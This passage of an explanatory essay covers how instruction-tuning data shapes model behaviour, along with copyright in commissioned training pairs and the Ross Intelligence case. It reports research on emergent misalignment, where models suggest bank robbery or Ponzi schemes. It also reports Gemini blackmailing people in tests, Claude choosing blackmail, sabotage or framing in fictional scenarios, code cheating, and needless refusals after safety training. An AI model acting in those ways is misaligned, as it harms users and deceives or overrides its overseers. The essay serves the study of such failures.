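The models in these studies predict ratings. A chatbot trained on answers people wrote might also learn group differences that ratings don't capture, such as which relatives a writer suggests consulting before a marriage. Researchers can use surveys of annotators' backgrounds to decide where to look for such effects, but not to establish that a model has acquired them.

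### Positions that nobody ordered

A collection can also give a model political positions that nobody intended. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen base models on either WildChat, which contains real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, or the synthetic Alpaca collection. Both are meant to teach general instruction following. At regular points during training, the researchers asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic.

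Fine-tuning the smallest Llama model on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning it on Alpaca raised that share by only one point but raised support for immigration by 15. The difference matches the training data, where 72.3% of WildChat's responses on related topics were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

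The writers here were models, but human annotators who share a tendency could have the same effect. A company that gives annotators no rule on immigration will still get a position on it, because they have to write some answer. PLLuM's rule that responses stay neutral on matters of taste is one way to choose that position deliberately.

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on two popular sets of preference data and concluded that this hardly changed the models' positions. In their own results, however, one method raised support on climate change by 27 points, nearly twice the rise in support for immigration that came from Alpaca. Most changes were smaller, which the researchers plausibly attribute to the data. The preferred and rejected responses usually differ in length or tone but take the same position, so training on them does little to shift the model's position.

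To test this, they built 9,453 comparisons in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. The result depended on the training method. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, raised support for immigration by 53 points when the supportive response was preferred. When the opposing response was preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. Reinforcement learning with a strong penalty for diverging from the SFT model changed support by two points at most, while a weaker penalty allowed larger changes. The positions a model learns in SFT can therefore persist through later training, but a developer can change them by using comparisons between clearly opposed responses and a training method that allows large enough changes.

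### Learning to refuse

A commissioner's most important rules often concern what a model must not do. After training on 13 full or partial refusals, LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts. It responded safely to 18 of the 20 prompts without malicious intent, but only six of the ten with it.

Adding more refusals can make a model refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. If every question about opening locks in a collection is paired with a refusal, and none comes from a tenant who has lost a key, the model has no example of helping that tenant. When this problem begins depends on how similar the refused prompts are to ordinary ones and whether the collection also contains similar-looking prompts with full answers, so there is no fixed number of refusals that is too many.

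Pęzik and colleagues measured both kinds of failure in the PLLuM project's models using 18,656 harmful prompts and 9,724 harmless ones, written in ten styles of attack.

| PLLuM model | Unsafe responses to harmful prompts: after SFT | After preference training | Refusals of harmless prompts: after SFT | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12B | 77.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| 8x7B | 70.6% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 8.7% |
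| Llama 8B | 78.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 5.3% |
| Llama 70B | 70.7% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 5.2% |

SFT left the 12B model slightly less safe than the base model, which gave unsafe responses to 72.8% of the harmful prompts. Preference training almost eliminated unsafe responses but increased needless refusals more than fivefold. If 100 of 10,000 requests to this model were harmful and the test rates applied, preference training would prevent about 77 unsafe responses and add about 266 needless refusals. The number of needless refusals would probably be lower in everyday use, because most ordinary requests look much less like an attack than the test prompts did.

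PLLuM's results leave open whether demonstrations can teach refusal. Adversarial prompts made up only 3% of its human-written pairs, and many of these were trick questions rather than dangerous requests. The preference data contained more than 40,000 annotated items with a strong emphasis on safety, and annotators wrote their own response when none of the models' responses was acceptable. The training method, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), combines comparing responses with ordinary training to predict the preferred one. The second stage therefore included something much like SFT on safe answers, which may account for part of the improvement.

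Results from a much larger model family support this reading. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* describes a 2026 experiment on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers trained the base models with SFT alone and compared them with the released versions, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The two were very similar in how often they answered harmful prompts, refused harmless ones and cheated on a programming task. The researchers caution that this may not hold for other companies' models or later versions of Gemini, but the experiment shows that SFT can set most of a model's safety behaviour when the pairs cover it.

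### When bad answers change more than their subject

Guidelines tell writers how to answer particular requests, but a model may also learn something more general from the answers. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious responses to prompts unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment.

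Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced emergent misalignment by training models on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions on each subject, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a copy of GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. Models trained on the correct answers didn't become misaligned, so additional fine-tuning alone wasn't the cause.

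The researchers next mixed good and bad answers, keeping the total at 6,000. Some misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were bad for health advice, and when 75% were bad for code. Lower proportions may also cause misalignment, because the researchers tested only some proportions and 44 prompts. Activity inside the model associated with toxic characters in fiction and other text increased when only 5% of the answers were bad, although the model's responses still looked normal.

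Wang and colleagues found that artificially increasing this activity made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and that reducing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. In their explanation, the base model has learned to imitate many kinds of people and characters. Bad advice is more likely to come from a malicious or sarcastic character than from a helpful one, so training on it makes such a character more prominent, which then affects the model's answers on other subjects.

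A simple calculation shows how this could produce a threshold. Suppose a model is undecided between two characters. A careful adviser gives a bad answer 5% of the time and a malicious one 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each bad answer multiplies the odds of the malicious adviser by 0.90/0.05 = 18, while each good answer multiplies them by 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11. If a share $f$ of the answers is bad, the odds of the malicious adviser grow over many examples when

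$$f \log\frac{0.90}{0.05} + (1-f)\log\frac{0.10}{0.95} > 0$$

This holds when $f$ is above about 44%. Other probabilities would move the threshold, which might be why health advice and code differ. However, a real model can show a mixture of traits instead of a single character.

The same reasoning suggests that honest human mistakes should do less harm, because a mistake that well-meaning people often make is weak evidence about the writer's character. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on several sets of human-written material, including code with security flaws from public projects and wrong solutions to mathematics problems. The flawed sets caused only slightly more misalignment than the sound ones, and not consistently. They also didn't activate the toxic character in the same way.

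Some of these models gave offensive or reckless answers, but mainly when their output was becoming incoherent. Among the models that stayed coherent, the rate was below 1%. Training on correct human-written code had a similar effect, so errors weren't the main cause. When GPT-4o lightly reworded the human responses before training, both problems decreased. The researchers suspect that the human text was too unlike what the model would have written. They don't rule out emergent misalignment from human writing, especially if the writers are deliberately malicious, but their evidence is mildly reassuring about ordinary annotators' errors.

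In later work, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes emergent misalignment as robust across model families, sizes and training methods, but its cause as still contested. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) estimates how much individual training examples contribute to the effect and concludes that dividing them into benign and malign is too simple. A reviewer who removes every answer that looks bad may therefore leave in others that contribute to misalignment.

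The starting model also matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used models' internal activity on test questions before narrow fine-tuning to predict how well aligned their answers to those questions would be afterwards. Two companies with different starting models could therefore train on the same flawed pairs and get different behaviour.

### Removing bad answers or replacing them

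Emergent misalignment is fairly easy to reverse, at least in these experiments. Wang and colleagues trained a model on insecure code, then fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code. Afterward, only 0.1% of its answers to the test prompts were misaligned. Fine-tuning it on the same number of correct health answers instead reduced the rate to 0.5%. They recommend checking the data used near the end of training most carefully.

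Deleting bad examples can be much less effective than adding good ones. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* examines three of Gemini's faults. The model sometimes denied that the year was 2026, sometimes blackmailed people in a contrived test, and expressed negative emotion when repeatedly told it was wrong. The researchers trained a Gemini base model on 10,000 prompts, with responses from either a finished Gemini model or the models that had supplied training data for Olmo 3. The first two faults appeared after training on Gemini's responses but were largely absent after training on the others. The negative emotion hardly depended on which model had written the responses, so the researchers concentrated on the first two faults.

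The researchers then looked for the responses that caused these behaviours. For 734 of the prompts, either Gemini's response or the other models' response mentioned a date. The confusion about the year went away when the researchers replaced Gemini's responses to these prompts, but barely changed when they deleted the prompts and responses instead. The same happened with blackmail when they replaced or deleted the responses to 540 role-play prompts. Apparently deletion had little effect because the rest of Gemini's responses still suggested the behaviour and nothing left in the collection taught the model an alternative.

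All these responses came from models, so the result may not hold for human writers. If it does, a project that finds a shared bad habit among its annotators should have them rewrite the affected responses, because deleting only the worst ones may not remove the habit from the model.

Good behaviour can spread to other subjects too. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with health conversations, in which they rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. The model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and cheating in code. The training used rewards rather than demonstrations, but the result supports the view that models learn general traits from narrow examples.

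### Showing the behaviour and explaining it

If a model infers general traits from examples, it may help to tell it what the examples are meant to teach. Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long public description of the values and behaviour it wants from them. The company has also compared several ways of teaching principles like these.

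In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where, working on its own, it could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. It took the unethical option 22% of the time on average. After the researchers fine-tuned it on about 10,000 model-written examples of an assistant behaving well in similar situations, the rate fell only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons more fully, the rate fell to about 3%.

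Examples without such scenarios worked even better. In these, users described their own ethical dilemmas, and the assistant gave careful advice in line with the constitution. This achieved the best result with 3 million tokens of training text, while examples resembling the test needed about 85 million. The advice examples also improved behaviour more in a broader set of tests. The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude had rewritten each response with the relevant part of the constitution in view, and without this step the rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

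In a separate experiment, researchers taught a model principles without example conversations. They trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave admirably, then gave it ordinary SFT. The rate in the blackmail test fell from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Converting the documents into questions and answers taught the model the constitution's contents less effectively, which fits the earlier evidence that SFT is a poor way to add new facts.

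Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles can work better than demonstrating behaviour alone, and that doing both works best. Their first comparison shows that a model can learn much more from one response than from another that makes the same decision. It doesn't quite test principles against demonstrations, because a response that explains its reasons is still an example to copy. The researchers also tested only Anthropic's models, and Claude wrote nearly all the training text.

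Human writers could give a reason when they refuse or advise against something. A refusal that consists only of "I can't help with that" doesn't show whether the problem was the subject, the method or the user's intention. If the writer explains that certain tablets could be dangerous when crushed, the model has a better basis for answering other questions about medicine. But the reason has to match what the data's commissioner wants the model to learn, so the guidelines also need to explain the purpose of each rule to the writers.

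## Are human-written answers still needed?

When OpenAI began work on InstructGPT, a model could not easily have written the training responses, because GPT-3 tended to continue a request instead of answering it. *Self-Instruct* (2023) describes a way around this problem. The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 tasks, each with one worked example. They repeatedly showed GPT-3 a list of eight instructions, six written by people and two it had generated earlier, and had it continue the list, which base models do well. GPT-3 then wrote inputs and answers for the new instructions, again by imitating examples. Software removed input-answer pairs with obvious defects and instructions too similar to existing ones. The collection grew to 52,445 instructions with 82,439 answers.

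GPT-3 wrote the answers in the collection itself, and many were wrong. One of the researchers checked 200 and accepted only 58%. Yet training GPT-3 on the collection raised its score on 119 unfamiliar research tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, measured by word overlap with reference answers. An early OpenAI model trained on human demonstrations scored 40.8. Since the answers came from GPT-3, the training could hardly have taught it new facts, and it mostly learned to answer the request and stop.

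By 2023, Meta's fine-tuned model could often write answers as good as its annotators' own, so the company had them compare answers instead. According to *Llama 2*, annotators wrote a prompt, chose the better of two model responses and recorded how much better it was. Meta collected about 1.4 million of these comparisons, more than 50 for every human-written answer.

Models now write most of the responses in open collections. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (Ichinose, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares its own data with six public collections. Models wrote the responses in all six, while real users wrote the prompts in three. *HSS-Synth* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 open datasets and methods and lists a model or a mixture of models as the source of each. By contrast, synthetic pairs made up only 7% of PLLuM's training set, partly because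 many models' licences restrict training on their output.

### Why familiar text is easier to learn from

Besides being cheap, synthetic responses may have a technical advantage, because models seem to learn more from text to which they already assign a high probability. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, trained Mistral-7B, a small chat model, on 1,000 school mathematics problems and, separately, on 1,000 algebra problems. They used either the human-written solutions that came with the problems or solutions by GPT-4.

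| Training solutions | Trained and tested on school problems | Trained and tested on algebra | Trained on algebra, tested on school problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 18.5% | 41.3% |
| Human | 43.4% | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4 | 59.7% | 30.2% | 55.3% |

The human solutions helped only slightly with the subject they covered, and the algebra solutions reduced the model's accuracy on school problems by more than a third. GPT-4's solutions improved accuracy on both. The difference was smaller for Llama 2 13B, which scored 36.4% on school problems after training on human solutions and 42.8% after training on GPT-4's.

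GPT-4's algebra solutions were twice as long as the human ones, so the added detail could be part of the explanation. But when GPT-4 wrote even longer, step-by-step solutions, accuracy on algebra was only 23.9%. Ren and colleagues also had GPT-4 expand the human solutions, and versions in its own style usually worked better than versions that imitated the human style. They suggest perplexity as an explanation, since it was much lower for model-written solutions before training began. However, both of their models were already chat models and may have become familiar with this style during earlier fine-tuning, so a base model might benefit less.

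Familiarity could matter because training pushes harder on tokens to which the model gives a low probability. The model gives every possible next token a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct token has probability $p$, the slope of the loss $-\log p$ with respect to that token's score is $-(1-p)$. The upward push on the score is therefore 0.2 for a token with a probability of 80% and 0.8 for one with a probability of 20%. A correct solution in unfamiliar wording pushes much harder on the model than an equally correct one in familiar wording, and much of that push has nothing to do with mathematics.

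*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that models tended to forget more of their other skills when their answers on the new task moved further from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. The size of the parameter change did not reliably predict forgetting. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy problem with handwritten digits and 71% in language models. Lambert quotes the 96% figure, but the 71% figure is more relevant to instruction data.

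Suppose a model solves a problem correctly 60% of the time, with various solutions. If training makes it use only its correct solutions, in the same proportions as before, the reverse KL divergence is $\log(1/0.6)$, or 0.51. If training makes it always reproduce a tutor's solution that originally had a probability of 0.001, the divergence is $\log(1000)$, or 6.9. Both changes make the model always right, but the second is much larger.

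Reinforcement learning resembles the first case because the model learns from its own responses. Shenfeld and colleagues found that it caused less forgetting than SFT. But SFT on responses from a model trained with reinforcement learning did equally well, so the advantage came from the responses, not the training method. Responses from a strong outside model aren't always a good substitute for the model's own. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) reports that models that handle images forgot less when trained on their own reasoning than on GPT-4o's.

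A developer can also collect responses from several sources and choose the one that best fits the model being trained. In *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) collected correct solutions to each problem from several models and kept the one with the highest probability under the model they were training. This raised average scores by 13.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B and by about 3 to 5 points for three other models, compared with using only the strongest model's solutions. The experiment included no human-written responses, so it supports matching responses to models but doesn't show that synthetic responses fit better than human ones.

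### When familiar text isn't enough

A model can learn little from text that is too close to what it would write anyway. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on solutions from a fine-tuned copy of the same model. Average scores were 4 to 7 points lower than with the original dataset, and they attribute the drop to a loss of variety. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that sampling responses once from the initial model wasn't enough to prevent forgetting, but drawing new samples on every pass through the data could reduce it substantially.

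Ichinose and colleagues' method is harder to reconcile with the idea of fit. It builds each response by repeatedly picking the token whose probability increased most between the base model and the finished chat model, among tokens that are plausible under the chat model. This is meant to remove knowledge that both models share and leave the behaviour of an assistant. In one experiment, the researchers then trained the same base model on these responses, to which it had assigned a relatively low probability. It scored 63.2 on a test of real users' requests, compared with 60.2 after training on ordinary responses. A model graded this test, and the researchers did not measure forgetting, so training on unfamiliar text may still have done some harm.

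### What people still do better

Grading by models may favor model-written responses. In *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) had four models compare human-written responses with model-written ones, and all four strongly preferred the latter. Lyu and colleagues didn't ask people to make the same comparison, so people might share this preference. When the models could consult a human-written answer while comparing two model responses, three of the four agreed with people more often. GPT-4's agreement rose from 59.4% to 62.6%. Human-written answers also helped more than answers by GPT-4 Turbo.

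Experts chose between human and model texts when Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built *HoWToBench*, a test of Chinese writing with 1,302 tasks, from poems to contracts. For each task, two experts compared a human text with responses from GPT-4o, GLM-4-Plus and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They replaced only 137 of the human texts (10.5%) with a model's response. Choosing at random among the four texts would have replaced about three quarters of the human ones.

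The design of this comparison favored the human writers. Their texts came from literary and professional websites, and a model had filtered out the weaker ones. The researchers also derived the tasks from these texts. For example, a model might have to write a story from a summary of a human's story, and its version was then compared with the original. The three models are also well behind the best models of late 2026. The result shows that good professional writing was better than those models' output, but a developer who hires annotators can't expect every response to be that good.

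Human texts can also be more valuable as sources than as responses. Peng and colleagues used 12 expert-written criteria to select web texts about subjects such as history and law, then had a model write a prompt to match each text. The texts made poor responses. The best results came from giving a model the text and having it answer the prompt. Training on these answers produced an average score of 57.8, compared with 55.2 for answers written without the text. Scores rose by nine points for following instructions but only about one point for writing.

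People could also supply prompts, since users ask for things that a model may not generate. Ichinose and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B on real users' requests give this some support. The LMSYS prompts in the table come from a million recorded conversations between people and chatbots.

| Source of prompts | Writer of responses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Real users (WildChat) | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 21.7 |
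| A model (Magpie) | Llama 3 70B | 26.9 |
| Real users (LMSYS) | Llama 3.1 405B | 30.9 |
| Real users (LMSYS) | Gemma 2 27B | 36.2 |
| Rewritten web text (WebR-Pro) | GPT-4o mini | 37.2 |
| Real users (LMSYS) | Gemma 3 27B | 48.3 |

All three collections with LMSYS prompts did better than the fully synthetic Magpie. But WildChat, which also has real prompts, did worst, and changing who answered the LMSYS prompts made a difference of up to 17 points. Real prompts probably help, but they don't make up for weak responses.

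### What PLLuM's pairs could not teach

PLLuM's developers argue for human-written pairs because models carry English habits into Polish. Their own results are less encouraging on a benchmark by Pęzik and colleagues, which tests models with 600 questions about Polish history, culture, grammar and vocabulary.

| Base model | Vendor's own chat model | Base model trained on PLLuM's pairs | Same training after more pretraining in Polish |
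|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 23.0 | 22.3 | 56.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 35.3 | 32.2 | 67.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.7 | 24.7 | 58.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.8 | 38.7 | 65.2 |

Without extra pretraining, three of the four base models scored lower when fine-tuned on PLLuM's pairs than with their vendors' fine-tuning. Pęzik and colleagues conclude that the pairs degrade a model that hasn't seen enough Polish. But they don't report the base models' scores before fine-tuning, so the results show only that the vendors' fine-tuning worked better on this test. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of human writing, because about half of PLLuM's pairs were converted or synthetic.

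The extra pretraining raised scores by 26 to 35 points, understandably, since the test mostly checks knowledge. Two general-purpose models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, scored 76.0 and 89.2, higher than any PLLuM model. A developer therefore doesn't need Polish annotators to teach a model Polish history. Annotators are more useful for teaching conventions such as email punctuation, which the test doesn't measure.

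### Editing instead of writing

PLLuM's annotators also corrected replies from early versions of its models. An edited response can combine a person's knowledge with wording that the model is already likely to produce. Suppose a model drafts 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, and an expert replaces 20 of them with tokens that had a probability of 0.05. The 180 unchanged tokens contribute 40 to the loss and the 20 corrections contribute 60, so most of the training signal comes from the tenth of the response that the expert changed. In practice, a correction also changes the probabilities of the words after it. A tired editor may also miss a mistake that reads fluently.

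Developers can also have the model rewrite an expert's answer in the model's own style. *RAFT* (2026) warns that this can change the meaning, so it adds a filter. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) trains a model to do the rewriting, checks that each new version still completes the task, and uses the expert's original if it doesn't. This method reduced forgetting more than rewriting with a fixed prompt. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes the simpler precaution of mixing the new pairs with responses the model generated and examples from its earlier training.

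### From a rubric to a reward

AI companies still buy complete answers, but they now want much more from experts. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. On one project, several hundred people wrote prompts, an ideal answer to each, and a rubric, which is a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Other workers explain each step of their answer in the style of a model's written reasoning, or look for prompts that current models fail. Teams of lawyers, consultants or bankers invent a hundred or more documents for a fictional company, which another team uses to test models on realistic office work.

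Some of this material may not have been written by humans. The data companies forbid the use of AI, but one retail specialist started using chatbots after the time allowed for each task fell from eight hours to three and a half.

Rubrics are useful because most work has no automatic test. A computer can test a program by running it, but it can't test a financial analysis or an advertisement that way. Suppose a pharmacist writes a rubric for the earlier prompt about hiding tablets in a father's food. The model writes four responses, and a second model checks each one against the rubric.

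| Criterion | Points | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist first | 4 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Warns that crushing makes some tablets dangerous | 3 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Addresses whether hiding them is wrong | 2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Suggests finding out why he refuses them | 1 | no | no | no | no |
| Total | 10 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The developer can add response A to the instruction pairs and discard the rest. Ichinose and colleagues tried a version of this without task-specific rubrics. A grading model scored five responses to each prompt from 1 to 10, and the researchers trained on the highest-scoring one. Compared with training on a single response, this improved results on real users' requests in seven of nine combinations of models, and the average gain across all nine was 1.3 points. On a smaller test, it improved results in only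 two of the nine.

The other option is reinforcement learning, which uses all four responses. Their average score is 6, so they are 3, 0, −1 and −2 points from the average. In the form of the loss that Shenfeld and colleagues give, these differences become weights:

$$L = -\frac{1}{4}\left(3\log p_A + 0\log p_B - 1\log p_C - 2\log p_D\right)$$

Here $p_A$ is the probability the model gives to response A, and so on. Lowering this loss makes A more likely and C and D less likely, while B has no direct effect. Many methods also rescale the weights. If all four responses had the same score, every weight would be zero and the model would learn nothing. This helps explain why developers pay for prompts that models don't yet answer well. A rubric with several criteria also helps on hard prompts, because it can distinguish a poor response from a slightly better one.

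The pharmacist has decided what a good answer contains and how much each part matters, without writing one. A social worker might give the most points to finding out why the father refuses his tablets. Writing these decisions down as points makes them easier to inspect. Feng and colleagues set explicit weights in their writing test because models that combined several qualities into one grade did so inconsistently, sometimes averaging them and sometimes emphasising a few. People also need to check the grading model's decisions, such as whether a vague remark counts as a warning.

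A rubric can't penalise a fault that its author didn't foresee. A response that meets all four criteria but cites a made-up law would still get ten points, and training would reinforce the made-up law along with the rest of the response. To prevent this, someone has to read the responses during training and add criteria when new faults appear.

A rubric also can't reward something the model never does. None of the four responses suggests finding out why the father refuses his tablets, so the last criterion has no effect. If the model makes this suggestion in 1% of its responses, a set of four will include it about 4% of the time and a set of 64 about 47% of the time. If the model never makes it, drawing more responses won't help, and someone has to write a response that includes it or add it to one of the model's own.

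## Who owns the pairs, and what may others do with them after release?

The person who writes an answer usually owns the copyright in it, unless writing it was part of a job. Copyright arises without registration or a notice. So a developer who pays for instruction pairs doesn't always own them. Even a developer who does own them can't license text that a writer copied from somewhere else.

Copyright protects wording, not facts or ideas. Anyone may restate the facts in a geneticist's comparison of laboratory methods, but reproducing the paragraphs generally requires permission. Very short responses often have no protection because they leave no room for creative choices. For example, copyright doesn't protect "Solo" as the answer to a question about the Han Solo film. Many of the InstructGPT demonstrations were so short that anyone might be free to copy them. A developer can also hold a copyright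 in the selection and arrangement of a collection, even if some of the pairs aren't protected individually.

### Employees, contractors and volunteers

In the United States, an employer owns what its employees write within the scope of their jobs. In Poland, where PLLuM hired its linguists, the employer normally acquires the economic rights when it accepts the work. Ownership is less clear for a contest like the one at Databricks, because explaining how to build a campfire isn't an obvious part of a salesperson's job. A company that asks its whole staff to write pairs is therefore safer with a written agreement.

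American contractors keep the copyright in what they write unless they sign it away. A contract can call their writing a "work made for hire", which would make the client the legal author, but this works only for nine kinds of commissioned work, such as contributions to a collective work, and instruction pairs may or may not qualify. A signed assignment avoids the question by transferring the copyright to the client. When a developer buys pairs from a data company that hires freelancers, it needs such agreements between each writer and the data company, and between the data company and itself.

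Volunteers usually keep their copyright. Projects such as OpenAssistant and Aya can publish the messages without owning them, but they need each contributor's lasting permission to do so under the chosen licence. Contributors normally give this permission by accepting terms when they sign up. If those terms allow only one licence, a project that later wants another would have to ask thousands of people, many of whom took part for a few days.

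Someone who edits an existing pair owns at most the changes, so when Aya's volunteers edited pairs, their permission didn't replace permission from whoever owned the originals.

### Ross Intelligence's 25,000 memos

The best-documented dispute over copying in commissioned training pairs involves Ross Intelligence, a start-up that built a legal search engine. Lawyers asked it questions in plain language, and it returned passages from about ten million court opinions, which are free of copyright. To train it, Ross needed legal questions matched with good and bad answers.

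Ross asked to license material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor, according to the trial judge in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc.* (Bibas, 2025). Ross then bought about 25,000 memos from a contractor, LegalEase Solutions.

The appeal court's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) describes how LegalEase and a subcontractor wrote the memos. Each memo had one legal question and four to six passages from court opinions. The writers labelled the passages great, good, topical or irrelevant, and each memo needed at least one passage with each label.

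LegalEase's writers used thousands of Westlaw's headnotes to frame the questions. A headnote is an editor's short summary of one point of law. It appears above the opinion and links to the relevant passage. Westlaw's editors aim for at most 800 characters and generally follow the court's language, but each headnote has to make sense to someone who hasn't read the opinion. The passage that LegalEase's writers labelled "great" was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross thus got both the question and the best answer from its competitor's editorial work, although the text of the answer was public.

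LegalEase had given its lawyers a guide that told them to build questions from headnotes but not simply to copy and paste them. The real memos are under seal, so Bibas invented an example from a well-known Supreme Court opinion on originality:

| Text | Opening words |
|---|---|
| Court opinion | "Original, as the term is used in copyright, means only that" |
| Westlaw headnote | "Originality, for copyright purposes, means that" |
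| Question in the memo | "Does originality for copyright purposes mean that" |

The writer has turned the headnote into a question and changed almost nothing else.

### How the courts ruled

Thomson Reuters sued for infringement of 21,787 headnotes, among other material. In 2023, Bibas left most of the dispute to a jury. He then studied the evidence again, postponed the trial planned for August 2024 and changed his mind. He compared 2,830 headnotes one by one with the questions and the opinions, and found copying so obvious in 2,243 that no reasonable jury could disagree. Those 2,243 are about a tenth of all the headnotes at issue, and he left the others for trial.

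Ross argued that the headnotes were too close to the opinions to have a copyright of their own. Bibas disagreed, comparing an editor to a sculptor, who creates something by choosing what to cut from a block of marble. He also rejected Ross's claim that any infringement was innocent. In American law, innocence can reduce damages but doesn't excuse the copying, and it didn't help Ross because Westlaw's headnotes carry a copyright notice.

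The remaining defence was fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh four factors. Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm, summarises how Bibas decided them:

| Factor | Favored | Reason or meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | Thomson Reuters | Ross's use was commercial and served the same purpose, legal research |
| Nature of the original | Ross | whether the work is highly creative or mostly factual |
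| Amount used | Ross | how much the copier took |
| Effect on the market | Thomson Reuters | whether the use harms sales of the original, which he considered the most important factor |

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, upheld the decision. Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes her reasoning. The headnotes were original because editors had to decide how much background and reasoning each one needed to stand on its own. Using them to train software was "minimally transformative at best", meaning that it hardly changed their purpose. Ross never showed the headnotes to its users, but the court treated training as an intermediate step in building a competing service. Ross had advertised its product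 against Westlaw, and some law firms had switched to it.

The ruling may not be final. PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026) reports that Ross requested time until November 3 to seek a rehearing by the full court. Ross has since filed its petition, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. The petition still appeared to be pending in early December. Even if the ruling stands, a trial would have to settle which of the 2,243 headnotes are still in copyright and whether Ross infringed any others.

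### Two arguments about the ruling

Critics first argue that no one can own a one-sentence statement of law. Under the merger doctrine, copyright doesn't protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. A brief supporting Ross, *Thomson Reuters v ROSS Innovators Amici Brief AS FILED* (2025), argued that the doctrine rules out copyright in individual headnotes. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) says in its subtitle that the court "gets merger wrong".

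The objection is strong for headnotes that nearly repeat the opinion, but weaker for the 2,243 headnotes Bibas included. He included only those whose wording was close to the memo's question and unlike the court's, so there was at least one other way to make each point.

The second dispute is about fair use. Earlier rulings allowed companies to copy whole works for plagiarism detection and searchable digital libraries. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, criticised Bibas for not engaging with such cases. Thomson Reuters accepted in its appeal brief that such copying might sometimes be fair, but not when the aim is "a commercial substitute for the original" (Practice Source, *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*). Google's book search is different because it helps people find books without replacing them.

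Many of the commentators had taken sides. *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, on the site ChatGPT Is Eating the World, lists ten outside briefs for Ross, including one from Authors Alliance, and twelve for Thomson Reuters. Law professors filed briefs on both sides, and the site's author contributed to one for Ross. Thomson Reuters' supporters included RELX, whose LexisNexis service competes with Westlaw.

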